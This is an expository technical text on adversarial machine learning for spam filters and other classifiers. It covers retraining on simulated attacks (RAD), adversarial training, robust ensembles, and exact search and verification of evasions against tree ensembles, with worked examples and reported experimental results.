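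In these tests, the defender's estimates of the attacker's gains and costs were right on average, because the true values were the means of the defender's distributions. Another experiment varied the attacker's beliefs about his chance of being caught. When these beliefs were close to what the defender expected, the method did about as well as a game-theoretic filter that treated them as known. When they were far from what the defender expected, the method did better than that filter, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. The method did worse than the filter if the defender assumed more uncertainty than there was. Adversarial risk analysis reduces the harm from a wrong guess about the attacker, but the defender still has to guess, and the experiment did not test badly wrong guesses about gains and costs.

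The method also moves much of the computation from training to the moment a message arrives. If the attacker can alter any word, the number of possible original messages doubles with each word in the vocabulary. Limiting the attacker to a few added words keeps that number manageable, and the classifier can also use a sample of the originals instead of all of them. In the one-word experiment, sampling half of them typically halved the time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) offers a version for large problems that does the computation during training.

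The spammers in Naveiro and colleagues' experiments only added words. If spammers could also substitute words, the filter would have to account for every original message that could be turned into the received one by swapping equivalent words. A ten-word message in which each word has two possible substitutes could come from 59,049 originals, including itself, even if no words were added.

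## Retraining any learner on simulated attacks

The usual response to evasion is to label new messages and retrain the filter. Li and Vorobeychik call this a weak solution, because spammers adapt quickly and labelling is expensive. A defender can instead simulate the spammers' disguised messages, train on them in advance, and repeat until the simulation produces nothing new. In 2016, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a general algorithm called RAD (retraining with adversarial examples). It combines an ordinary learning algorithm with an attack oracle, any procedure that takes a classifier and a malicious example and returns the altered input that the attacker would send.

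RAD works as follows:

1. Give each malicious training example $x_i$ an empty list of variants, $N_i$.
2. Train the classifier on the original data and all the listed variants.
3. Run the oracle on each $x_i$ against this classifier.
4. If the oracle returns a variant that is not yet on the example's list, add it with the label "malicious".
5. If step 4 added anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and keep the classifier.

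Suppose the first round produces the toy filter that gives "cash" a weight of 2 and "winner" a weight of 1, and the spammer can change one word. He turns "cash winner" into "winner", which scores −0.2 and gets through. RAD adds "winner" to the training data as spam. If the second round gives both words a weight of 1.5, no single change gets the message through, so the oracle returns the original message and the loop stops.

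Step 2 does not depend on how the learner works, so RAD can use naive Bayes, an SVM or a neural network without modification. SMA, by contrast, works only with linear classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues had already used a similar loop to harden tree ensembles, but Li and colleagues were the first to analyse retraining in general.

### Finding an attack one feature at a time

In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues simulated the type of attacker who minimises $\min\{0,f(x)\}+c(x,x_i)$. As long as the filter flags his message, the first term is zero, so a slightly lower score brings him nothing and a step-by-step search has no slope to follow. The oracle therefore minimises a simpler function,

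$$Q(x)=f(x)+c(x,x_i).$$

If the classifier is linear, the features are continuous and the cost is strictly convex, this problem has a single solution, which standard methods find quickly. For other cases, Li and colleagues propose a search called coordinate greedy:

1. Start from the original message.
2. Pick a feature at random. If it is a yes/no feature, keep whichever value gives the lower $Q$. If it is continuous, move it a small step in the direction that lowers $Q$.
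3. Repeat step 2 until $Q$ hardly changes.
4. If the filter still flags the result, return the original message instead.

The filter with weights of 1.5 for "cash" and "winner", −1.5 for "meeting" and an offset of −1.2 gives the message "cash winner" a $Q$ of 1.8. If each change costs 1 and lowers the score by 1.5, it lowers $Q$ by 0.5. The search therefore makes all three changes and returns "meeting", with a score of −2.7. A real spammer with these costs would not make these changes, since they would cost him 3 and gain him only 2.7. Li and colleagues write that the oracle returns the original when no evasion is worth its cost, but step 4 checks only whether the message gets through. This mistake is on the safe side, because it makes the simulated attacker more active than the real one.

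A search that changes one feature at a time can also miss attacks, which is more dangerous for the defender. Suppose the spammer can swap "cash" for "money" and "winner" for "champion" at no cost, but removing a word without replacing it, or adding one without removing its equivalent, costs 2. If the substitutes have zero weight, making both swaps lowers the score to −1.2 at no cost. But the search has to make each swap in two steps. Removing the original word first lowers the score by 1.5 at a cost of 2, and adding the substitute first costs 2 without lowering the score. Neither first step reduces the score by more than it costs, so the search never leaves the original message and the filter wrongly appears safe.

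Random restarts reduce this problem by running the search from $L$ random starting messages and keeping the best result. In this example, a random start leads to the double swap a quarter of the time, so ten starts miss it about 6% of the time. With ten replaceable words instead of two, only one start in 1,024 would find the complete swap. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that restarts can be exponentially slow in general, but in their experiments the share of suboptimal attacks fell quickly after a few restarts, for several learners and for both kinds of features.

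### What the final training loss guarantees

When RAD stops, the training loss of the final classifier $\bar w$ is

$$R_N(\bar w)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_{\bar w}(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\;\sum_{x\in\{x_i\}\cup N_i}\ell\big(f_{\bar w}(x),+1\big)+\alpha\lVert\bar w\rVert_p^p .$$

Li and colleagues prove that this is at least as large as the lowest adversarial risk that any choice of weights can achieve on the training data. The proof takes three steps:

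1. The last round added nothing, so each attacker's reply to $\bar w$ is either the original message or already on his list. The training loss therefore includes the loss on that reply.
2. Losses are never negative. Removing the loss on every other version of each malicious message can only lower the total, and what remains is the adversarial risk of $\bar w$, written $L_A(\bar w)$.
3. No classifier has a lower adversarial risk than the best one.

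Together, the steps give

$$R_N(\bar w)\;\ge\; L_A(\bar w)\;\ge\;\min_w L_A(w).$$

Li and colleagues state only that the first quantity is at least as large as the last. The middle one, $L_A(\bar w)$, matters more to a defender because it is the risk of the classifier he is about to use. If the final training loss is low, that classifier withstands the simulated attacks on the training data. The defender can also calculate $L_A(\bar w)$ directly, since the last round has produced every attacker's reply. The bound mainly explains why a learner with no built-in model of attackers ends up resisting them.

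The published proof of the guarantee assumes, among other conditions, that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, which is realistic for an SVM but not for a neural network. The bound on $L_A(\bar w)$ holds even without an exact minimum, as long as the last search ran against the weights that training returned.

The loop also has to terminate. With yes/no features it always does, because each message has finitely many variants. With continuous features it may keep adding slightly different variants forever. Li and colleagues' runs that met the stopping condition took between 5 and 20 rounds. They also suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds or when the weights hardly change, but the proof does not cover a loop that stops early.

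The oracle must be at least as strong as the real attacker. If he finds a disguise that the oracle missed, that disguise may be on nobody's list, and step 1 of the proof fails. Li and colleagues allow for some failures by the search. If it returns a suboptimal attack with probability $p_L$, the number of training mistakes under the best attacks exceeds the bound by at most

$$B\,p_L+\tfrac12\Big(a+\sqrt{a^2+8B\,p_L\,a}\Big),\qquad a=\ln(1/p),$$

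with probability at least $1-p$, where $B$ is the number of malicious examples. With 1,000 malicious examples, $p_L=0.01$ and $p=0.05$, the allowance is about 19 messages. However, $p_L$ has to describe the search's failures on the final classifier. Retraining against one search method may favour classifiers on which that method happens to fail, so a rate measured on ordinary classifiers could be too optimistic.

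Finally, RAD must only add variants, because the spammer could return to any it removed. Giving old variants less weight also breaks the bound, as the next example shows.

### Every variant counts

Suppose the final classifier's hinge losses on a spam message and three variants are 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst-case methods, such as Teo and colleagues' column generation, use only the largest loss, 0.4, while RAD adds all four to get 0.8. The filter flags every version because each loss is below 1. If these are the spammer's only options, he sends the original and the adversarial risk is 0. If the defender gave each version a quarter of the weight, to keep the original balance between spam and legitimate mail, the total would be 0.2, which would no longer be an upper bound on the loss if a spammer chose the version with a loss of 0.4.

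Adding up the losses can cause false alarms. For example, five spammers might send the same message and know three disguises for it. The first disguise has the same feature vector as three honest messages, and the other two match four each. The learner can label each vector separately and makes as few training errors as possible.

At first the filter lets all three disguises through. The spammers use the first one, and RAD adds five copies of it as spam. These outnumber the three honest messages, so the next filter blocks that disguise. The spammers move to the second disguise and then the third, and each time five copies of spam outnumber four honest messages. When RAD stops, the filter catches all the spam but blocks 11 honest messages. Letting all three disguises through would have caused only five mistakes, all of them missed spam.

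The bound still holds here, since the final training loss is 11 mistakes. But the training loss counts each blocked disguise as a separate success, although the spammers need only one that works. An exact solution of the adversarial risk problem would compare blocking all three disguises with blocking none. Retraining also raises the share of spam in the training set, here from 5 of 16 messages to 20 of 31, which makes any learner more likely to flag a message as spam.

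### Experiments on email and digits

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with SMA on Enron emails, using 30 yes/no features because SMA could not handle many more. RAD ran much faster, and its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, was nearly as high as SMA's, especially when the attack model penalised changes to a message fairly heavily. An ordinary SVM was far easier to evade than either. The result is encouraging, but the problem was small, with few ways to disguise a message.

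The main experiments used a cost function that rises steeply with the number of changes:

$$c(x,x_i)=\exp\Big(\lambda\sqrt{1+\textstyle\sum_j(x_j-x_{ij})^2}\Big).$$

With yes/no features and $\lambda=0.5$, the cost is 1.6 for an unaltered message, 2.7 after three changes and 4.5 after eight. Only the increase over the starting value affects the attacker's choice. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the attacker more willing to change his message.

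Li and colleagues retrained naive Bayes, logistic regression, an SVM and a three-layer neural network on Enron emails with 2,000 yes/no features. Retraining made all four substantially harder to evade. The network was the weakest of them, although it had done comparatively well with continuous features. Retraining also made logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network much more robust on handwritten digits, where the features were the brightness of 784 pixels. The retrained classifiers' performance hardly depended on $\lambda$.

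In a test with several classes, an attacker tried to make a 1 or a 4 pass for a 2 or a 7. Retrained versions of an SVM and a three-layer network classified the digits almost perfectly despite the attacks. But some of the altered images may get the wrong training label. To evade the ordinary linear SVM, a 1 had to look nearly like a 2. RAD would still label such an image as a 1, which is wrong if a person would read it as a 2. The same problem arises with a spam message that has lost its sales pitch, and it becomes worse as $\lambda$ falls. The defender therefore has to set the attacker's penalty for making changes high enough to exclude variants that have changed class.

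Without an attack, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training on the digits and was sometimes better. Li and colleagues conclude that the added examples improve generalisation. The digit results are weaker evidence for spam filters, because legitimate messages often share a feature vector with disguised spam, whereas a digit with a few altered pixels rarely matches an image of another digit. Li and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, so their results do not show how many legitimate messages a retrained filter would block.

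They also tested wrong assumptions about the attacker. In one test, the defender trained against an exponential cost function while the attacker's was quadratic. In another, the attacker's cost function put a low penalty on substituting equivalent words, which the defender's model did not allow for. The retrained filters still resisted evasion well in both. But these tests changed only the attacker's cost function. The attacker still altered the same list of features and knew the classifier, so the tests give little evidence of how the filters would handle a kind of change that the simulation leaves out.

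Most of the computation that RAD adds comes from running the oracle on every malicious example. Clustering the spam, as SMA does, shortened the run time while accuracy remained fairly stable. A learner that updates its weights one example at a time can also train on only the new variants in each round, without starting over.

### From the training set to new messages

RAD's bound concerns the training data, but a defender also wants to resist disguised versions of messages he has never seen. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, prove a guarantee for unseen messages using a similar loop called CycleRobust. For each training example in turn, the loop uses a perfect oracle to find any allowed change that would fool the current classifier. If there is one, it updates the classifier on that variant. It stops after a full pass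 without a mistake.

The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the chosen family withstands every allowed attack. It depends on the family's Littlestone dimension $d$, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. To keep the error under attack below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, CycleRobust needs, up to a constant factor,

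$$m=\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

training examples and at most about $m\,d$ calls to the oracle. With $d=20$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, that is 460 examples and 9,200 calls. The result carries over to new inputs because the final classifier depends only on the few variants that caused an update.

The condition on $d$ is demanding. A rule that compares one number with a threshold has a Littlestone dimension of about 10 if there are 1,000 possible thresholds, but an infinite one if the threshold can take any value. Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on this dimension is unavoidable when the learner has access to the attacks only through the oracle. If the oracle is imperfect, they can guarantee resistance only to future attacks by the same procedure, and only if that procedure doesn't adapt.

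A learner can do better if it knows all the possible changes to its training examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a method that turns any ordinary learner into a robust one. If each example has $k$ possible variants, the method calls the learner a number of times that grows with $(\log k)^2$, and the number of training examples it needs does not depend on $k$. For instance, an attacker who can flip any of 30 yes/no features can produce about a billion variants of each example, but $(\log_2 k)^2$ is 900. Any such method needs at least on the order of $\log k$ calls in some cases. This result supports the general idea of making any learner robust by calling it repeatedly, but it does not extend to RAD, which is a different algorithm.

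### Adversarial training of neural networks

Neural networks are usually hardened by a faster version of the same idea, known as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues published an early form in 2014, and Madry and colleagues the most influential one in 2018. It aims to solve

$$\min_w\;\sum_i\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as small changes to every pixel. At each training step, the algorithm takes a few examples and searches for the change to each that raises the loss most. It usually does this by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and then back into the allowed region. Then it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, discards them and moves on.

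RAD trains the classifier fully before each new attack and keeps every altered input. Li and Vorobeychik point out that their guarantee no longer holds if attacks alternate with small weight updates, particularly if the altered inputs replace the originals.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that discarding old attacks can keep training from converging, even for a linear SVM. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in malicious inputs and −0.3 in benign ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5 in either class. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2. A classifier trained only on these shifted inputs gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original inputs the other way, to 0.8 and −0.8, and retraining on those makes the weight positive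 again. Dalvi and colleagues saw similar swings when their filter and spammer took turns adapting.

Keeping the old inputs stops the swings but does not necessarily give the best classifier. In a one-feature version of this example, the originals and the first shifted copies together average 0.05 for malicious inputs and −0.05 for benign ones. The retrained weight is therefore slightly positive, the attacker repeats his first reply, and the loop ends. But the best weight is zero, because the attacker can always reverse what the feature indicates. Minimising the exact worst-case loss, which is possible for linear SVMs, gives a weight of zero. Balcan and colleagues show that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice, and that the classifier at this equilibrium ignores all features that the attacker can reverse in this way.

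Their analysis assumes that each side responds fully before the other moves. Neural network training takes much smaller steps, so the proof does not imply that it always oscillates in this way. In their experiments, however, standard adversarial training also failed to converge.

Training sometimes works better with a milder inner attack than with the strongest one. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes an attack that looks among the altered inputs that fool the classifier and chooses one that does so by only a small margin, rather than the one with the highest loss. This resembles a spammer who stops changing his message as soon as it gets through. With this method, the paper derives a tighter upper bound on the adversarial risk than conventional adversarial training gives.

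In 2021, Montasser and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved that adversarial training protects against attacks on new inputs, even when the attacker uses the same search as in training. They also cited a 2018 finding that networks trained against projected gradient descent often failed to withstand it on new data. Researchers were still working on basic questions in 2025 and 2026. For example, convex losses are not adversarially consistent, so training may not minimise errors under attack even if its inner search for attacks is perfect. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, from 2026, still concerns data that a linear rule can separate.

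### A recent ensemble without simulated attacks

Some newer defences can also be applied to any learner but use random noise instead of simulated attacks. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train several classifiers on different subsets of the features. They prefer features that matter to the original classifier but can be changed slightly at random with little effect on its accuracy. They add random noise to the training data and decide each case using about a third of the classifiers, chosen at random.

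On unaltered data, the ensemble was 96.5% accurate and an SVM was 94.2% accurate. An attack that sends queries to find the decision boundary succeeded every time against the SVM and 32.5% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble's figure rose to 36.8% without the noise added to its training data, and to 51.5% without feature selection. Most of the protection therefore came from combining classifiers and selecting their features, and little came from the added noise.

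The test used 600 artificial data points with ten features, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the ensemble with other hardened classifiers. The attack was designed for convex classifiers, in which one class occupies a region without dents or holes. An ensemble's regions can have both, so some attacks may have failed because the search was poorly suited to the ensemble. A retrained SVM would also have been a more informative comparison than an ordinary one.

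## Finding the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble

Retraining is limited by how well it searches for attacks, and for most non-linear classifiers that search is approximate. But one can compute the smallest evading change exactly for tree ensembles, at least those of moderate size.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. A tree for spam might first test whether a message has more than 5 links and then whether it contains "cash". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees and flags the input if the total is above zero. In a random forest, the training algorithm grows each tree separately on a random sample of the data, so that the trees' errors partly cancel. In gradient boosting, it grows the trees one after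 another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The total stays constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. If a tree tests for more than 5 links, its output changes only when the number of links drops from 6 to 5, so cutting them from 12 to 10 has no effect. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so attacks such as projected gradient descent have no direction to follow. Attacks that only query the classifier still work, but Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh point out in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) that they need many queries and easily get stuck on the jagged boundary between the classes.

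The size of any successful attack is an upper bound on the smallest evading change. Verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change within some distance evades the classifier. An exact method finds the smallest change, so the result doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. The robust accuracy for any budget is then the fraction of test inputs that are classified correctly and whose smallest evading change exceeds that budget.

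### Why no fast method is likely to work for every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that evading a tree ensemble is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether yes/no variables can be set so that every clause in a formula is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

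The proof turns each clause into a small tree and each variable into a feature, which counts as true if its value is above 0.5. For example, the clause "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$" is false only when $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false. The leaf for that case gets the value $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and all the other leaves get +1.

If the formula has 13 clauses, an input that makes them all true scores 13. If any clause is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding such an input would also solve 3-SAT. Checking a proposed input is easy because it only requires running the input through the trees.

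This argument does not involve the distance to the original input, since it is already hard to decide whether the ensemble gives any input a positive score. But the result concerns the worst case, and the ensembles that people train may be easier. Some restricted ensembles are. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Andriushchenko and Hein that gives the exact robustness of boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test, in polynomial time. For an attacker with an L-infinity limit, this is possible because he can change every feature independently and each stump tests only one, so he can choose the best value for each feature separately.

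### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). They illustrate it with a single tree with two features and four leaves. The attacker starts at the point (0, 3), in leaf 1.

| Leaf | Region | Score | Features changed | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_0<1$ | −2 | 0 | 0 |
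| 2 | $1\le x_0<2$ | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $x_0\ge 2$, $x_1<1$ | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | $x_0\ge 2$, $x_1\ge 1$ | +2 | 1 | 4 |

The program has a binary predicate variable for each test: $p_0$ is 1 if $x_0<2$, $p_1$ is 1 if $x_0<1$, and $p_2$ is 1 if $x_1<1$. It also has a leaf variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input ends there and 0 otherwise. For the squared L2 distance, the full program is

$$\begin{aligned}
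\min\;\; & 4-3p_0-p_1+4p_2\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & p_1\le p_0\\
& l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1\\
& l_1+l_2=p_0=1-(l_3+l_4)\\
& l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2\\
& l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4\\
& -2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint keeps the tests consistent, because a number below 1 is also below 2. The next four make the tests and leaves agree. For example, if $p_0=1$, the input must end in leaf 1 or 2, and $p_1$ decides which. The last constraint requires the new score to be at least zero. (The caption of the paper's figure gives leaf 3 a value of +1, but the constraint uses −1. The solution is the same either way.)

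The objective works because only a few distances matter for each feature. The smallest change that puts $x_0$ between 1 and 2 sets it to 1, and the smallest that makes it 2 or more sets it to 2. The possible squared changes to $x_0$ are therefore 0, 1 and 4, and the weights on $p_0$ and $p_1$ reproduce these values. The solver picks leaf 2, with $p_0=1$ and the other two predicates at 0. Moving $x_0$ from 0 to 1 raises the score from −2 to +1 at a squared distance of 1. If the attacker minimises the number of changed features instead, the objective is $1-p_1+p_2$. Leaves 2 and 4 then tie, with one change each.

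An ensemble needs one set of leaf constraints per tree, and the last constraint adds up the scores of all the trees. Trees that share a test also share its predicate variable. For L-infinity, the program minimises an extra variable $b$ that must be at least as large as the change to every feature. The L0 version can give each feature its own weight in the objective, so it can represent a spammer who is reluctant to delete the word "cash". The defender can add constraints for features that depend on each other, such as requiring exactly one feature in a group to be present.

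Only the predicate variables have to be declared binary, because once they have values, the constraints force each leaf variable to 0 or 1. This gives the solver fewer variables to branch on. The program also avoids the very large constants $M$ that SMA needs. Its size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

### Symbolic prediction

Kantchelian and colleagues offer an approximate search for when the exact method is too slow and the attacker wants to change few features. At each step, the search makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest in the desired direction, and it stops when the input evades the classifier.

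Trying every change takes too long. A new value for a feature can affect the output only if it crosses a threshold, so there are about as many changes to try as there are tests in the ensemble, and each trial means running an altered input through every tree.

Symbolic prediction avoids this by following all the single-feature changes through a tree at once. It starts at the root with the original input and follows both branches at each test, tracking the values each feature would need. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. At each leaf it reaches with one change, it records the feature, the range of values that leads there, and the change in the tree's output.

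In the toy tree, the algorithm records that setting $x_0$ between 1 and 2 raises the score by 3, and setting it to 2 or more raises the score by 4. It drops leaf 3, which requires changing both features. After visiting every tree, it sorts these records and adds up the effects of each possible change. Here it would move to leaf 4, which requires changing the same number of features as leaf 2.

If $|f|$ is the size of the ensemble and $|T|$ the number of trees, trying every change takes time proportional to $|f|\,|T|\log(|f|/|T|)$, while symbolic prediction takes time proportional to $|f|\log|f|$. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, that is about 59 million steps against 0.2 million, ignoring constant factors. The speedup is at most about a factor of the number of trees, although the paper calls it exponential. The search is still fast enough to use during training, and Kantchelian and colleagues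 used it to harden boosted trees, a method they call adversarial boosting. Like RAD's coordinate greedy search, symbolic prediction can miss evasions that work only when several features change together.

### Seven classifiers on the same digits

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the robustness of tree ensembles and other classifiers on the simple task of telling a handwritten 2 from a 6. They trained seven models on 11,876 images from MNIST and chose 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change, under each norm, that would make the model misclassify the image.

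| Classifier | Test error | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | exact |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers, each set scoring by its maximum | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | best effort |
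| SVM with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade in all four norms, although they were among the most accurate. Negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade them. The SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, and the neural network resisted evasion about as well as the sets of linear classifiers. The linear model with the L1 penalty was much easier to evade than the one with the L2 penalty, because it put large weights on a few pixels.

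The trees are certainly fragile, because their distances are exact. The SVM's first place is uncertain, because Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent, or coordinate descent for L0, on the SVM and the neural network, and these searches may have missed smaller evading changes. The five best models also differ very little in accuracy. With 1,990 test images, an error of 0.20% means four mistakes and 0.25% means five. The error rates are optimistic, because Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately tuned the models on those same images to get the best model of each type.

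### Proving that no evasion is nearby

It may be enough for a defender to know that no change within the attacker's budget works, so the exact distance is often unnecessary. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is easy to check for a single tree. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. The size of the smallest evading change is the distance from the original input to the nearest box with the wrong label, and one pass through the tree finds it.

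With several trees, the attacker needs one leaf from each, and the leaves' boxes must overlap. Suppose a feature has the value 5 and the attacker can move it by up to 2. One tree gives +2 below 4 and −3 otherwise, and another gives +2 above 6 and −3 otherwise. The score at 5 is −6. No value is both below 4 and above 6, so the best score the attacker can achieve is −1. Adding each tree's best leaf without checking for overlap gives +4, which wrongly suggests that evasion is possible.

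Chen and colleagues represent each leaf as a point in a graph and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common region. Any set of mutually connected leaves (a clique) with one leaf from each tree therefore corresponds to a real input. Finding the clique with the highest score solves the problem exactly, in polynomial time if the number of features is small and fixed.

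Large ensembles have too many cliques to list, so the method merges the trees in small groups, lists the compatible combinations within each group, and adds up the groups' best scores. This overestimates what the attacker can achieve, so if the total is below zero, no evasion exists within the budget. Merging the groups again tightens the estimate, and the merging can stop at any time. A binary search over budgets then gives a guaranteed safe distance.

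Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest change by starting from random inputs that already evade the ensemble and moving them closer to the original. At each step, their attack replaces the leaf reached in one tree with another that is compatible with the leaves reached in the other trees. The replacement must bring the input closer to the original while still evading the ensemble. Reaching a new leaf may require changing several features, which symbolic prediction can't do in one step. On MNIST, a version that changed one feature at a time ended with L2 changes about twice as large.

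Both papers used ordinary boosted trees and compared their results with the exact MILP under the L-infinity norm. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the method found the exact distance, and the times are averages per input.

| Data | Chen and colleagues: safe distance ÷ exact | Time | Zhang and colleagues: attack distance ÷ exact | Time | MILP time in the two papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 1.06 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s; 0.013 s |
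| Web spam | 0.66 | 0.4 s | 1.25 | 0.05 s | 47 s; 28 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 1.00 | 5.1 s | 2.07 | 0.24 s | 6 min; 6 min |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 1.00 | 0.04 s | 68 min; 52 min |

For the larger models, the MILP was so slow that both papers ran it on only 50 inputs, so those ratios are approximate. Neither fast method is always accurate, but together they can confine the true distance to a narrow range. Trees are also fragile on data other than digits. On web spam, where each feature runs from 0 to 1, the average exact distance in Chen and colleagues' experiment was 0.00076.

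A cruder shortcut is to let the MILP's binary variables take fractional values. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this saved little time, and the safe distance for web spam fell to 0.0002.

### Searching the most promising leaves first

Devos, Meert and Davis point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) that each round of the merging method takes exponentially more work than the last, so the method often stalls after a few rounds, and that much of this work doesn't improve the estimate. Their algorithm, Veritas, chooses one leaf at a time. For each combination of leaves chosen so far, it adds their scores to the highest score of any compatible leaf in each remaining tree. It always extends the combination with the highest total.

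In the two-tree example, the +2 leaf of the first tree can be combined only with the −3 leaf of the second, for a total of −1. The −3 leaf of the first tree can be combined with at best a +2 leaf, which also gives −1. Veritas therefore rules out evasion after considering only the leaves of the first tree. A second version of the search gives less weight to the trees it hasn't reached yet, so it sooner finds a complete input that a defender can inspect or add to the training data.

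Devos and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit. Veritas gave a tighter estimate of the attacker's best score in all 12,600 comparisons, though this improved the final safe distance in only 15.5% of searches. It proved its distance optimal in 99% of searches. In 59% of the comparisons, it matched the merging method's best estimate more than 1,000 times faster.

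Veritas can also compute how far an attacker can move the score within a fixed limit on changes to the input, which is the measure Biggio and colleagues prefer. In one example, the ensemble predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. When the starting words were "live", "breaking", "news" and "war", Veritas found that adding "big" and "trailers" raised the prediction a hundredfold, much as spammers add innocent words to change a filter's score.

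### Ensembles built for quick verification

The problem remains hard despite better algorithms. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and finds that the time grows exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed the reverse, with the MILP taking 4.6 seconds for a random forest on MNIST under the L2 norm and 32.5 seconds for boosted trees. The number and depth of the trees probably matter more than the type of ensemble, but the 2025 paper does not establish how much of the variation they explain.

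In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues avoid the problem by training only ensembles that are easy to verify. The trees decide by majority vote. If the attacker's budget is $k$, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees must be more than $2k$ apart. The attacker can then push any one feature across thresholds in at most one tree. In the two-tree example, the thresholds 4 and 6 break this rule when the budget is 2, because they would have to be more than 4 apart.

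In such a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so they never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree's prediction, sorts these changes by size and combines just enough of them to flip the majority vote. Suppose there are five trees, and the three easiest to flip need changes of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. Combined, these changes have an L1 norm of 2.4, an L2 norm of 1.45 and an L-infinity norm of 1.1. If the total change is limited to 2, the attack fails under the L1 norm but succeeds under the other two. The check takes time proportional to $N+m\log m$ for $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total.

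Training is harder. Calzavara and colleagues first tried to select suitable trees from an ordinary random forest, but any two trees they picked had thresholds too close together. Their algorithm therefore grows several times as many trees as it needs, adds those with the fewest conflicts, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. This can fail, especially for large ensembles, but dividing the features into groups and training a smaller ensemble on each makes success more likely.

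Calzavara and colleagues verified their ensembles within seconds on ordinary hardware, using four public datasets. The ensembles were more robust than standard ones but less accurate on unaltered data, a loss the researchers call acceptable. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees.

The spread condition is restrictive for spam and malware detectors that use yes/no features. Such a feature has only one useful threshold, so no two trees can use the same feature. If a spam filter checks for 200 words and has 25 trees, each tree can use only 8 words on average. The same restriction applies to any feature when the attacker has an L0 budget, which lets him move a feature past all its thresholds.

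### Sensitivity and glitches

A defender can also verify whether an ensemble is sensitive to a group of features, meaning that changing them arbitrarily can change its decision. This matters because an attacker may have complete control over a few features, such as the text he adds to a message, and none over the rest. Researchers published a method for verifying sensitivity in 2025, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes a symbolic way to measure it. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) also offers certificates, but they apply to a linear model built from a forest's paths and measure distance between those paths, so a defender can't use them to work out how far a spammer would have to change his message to evade the forest.

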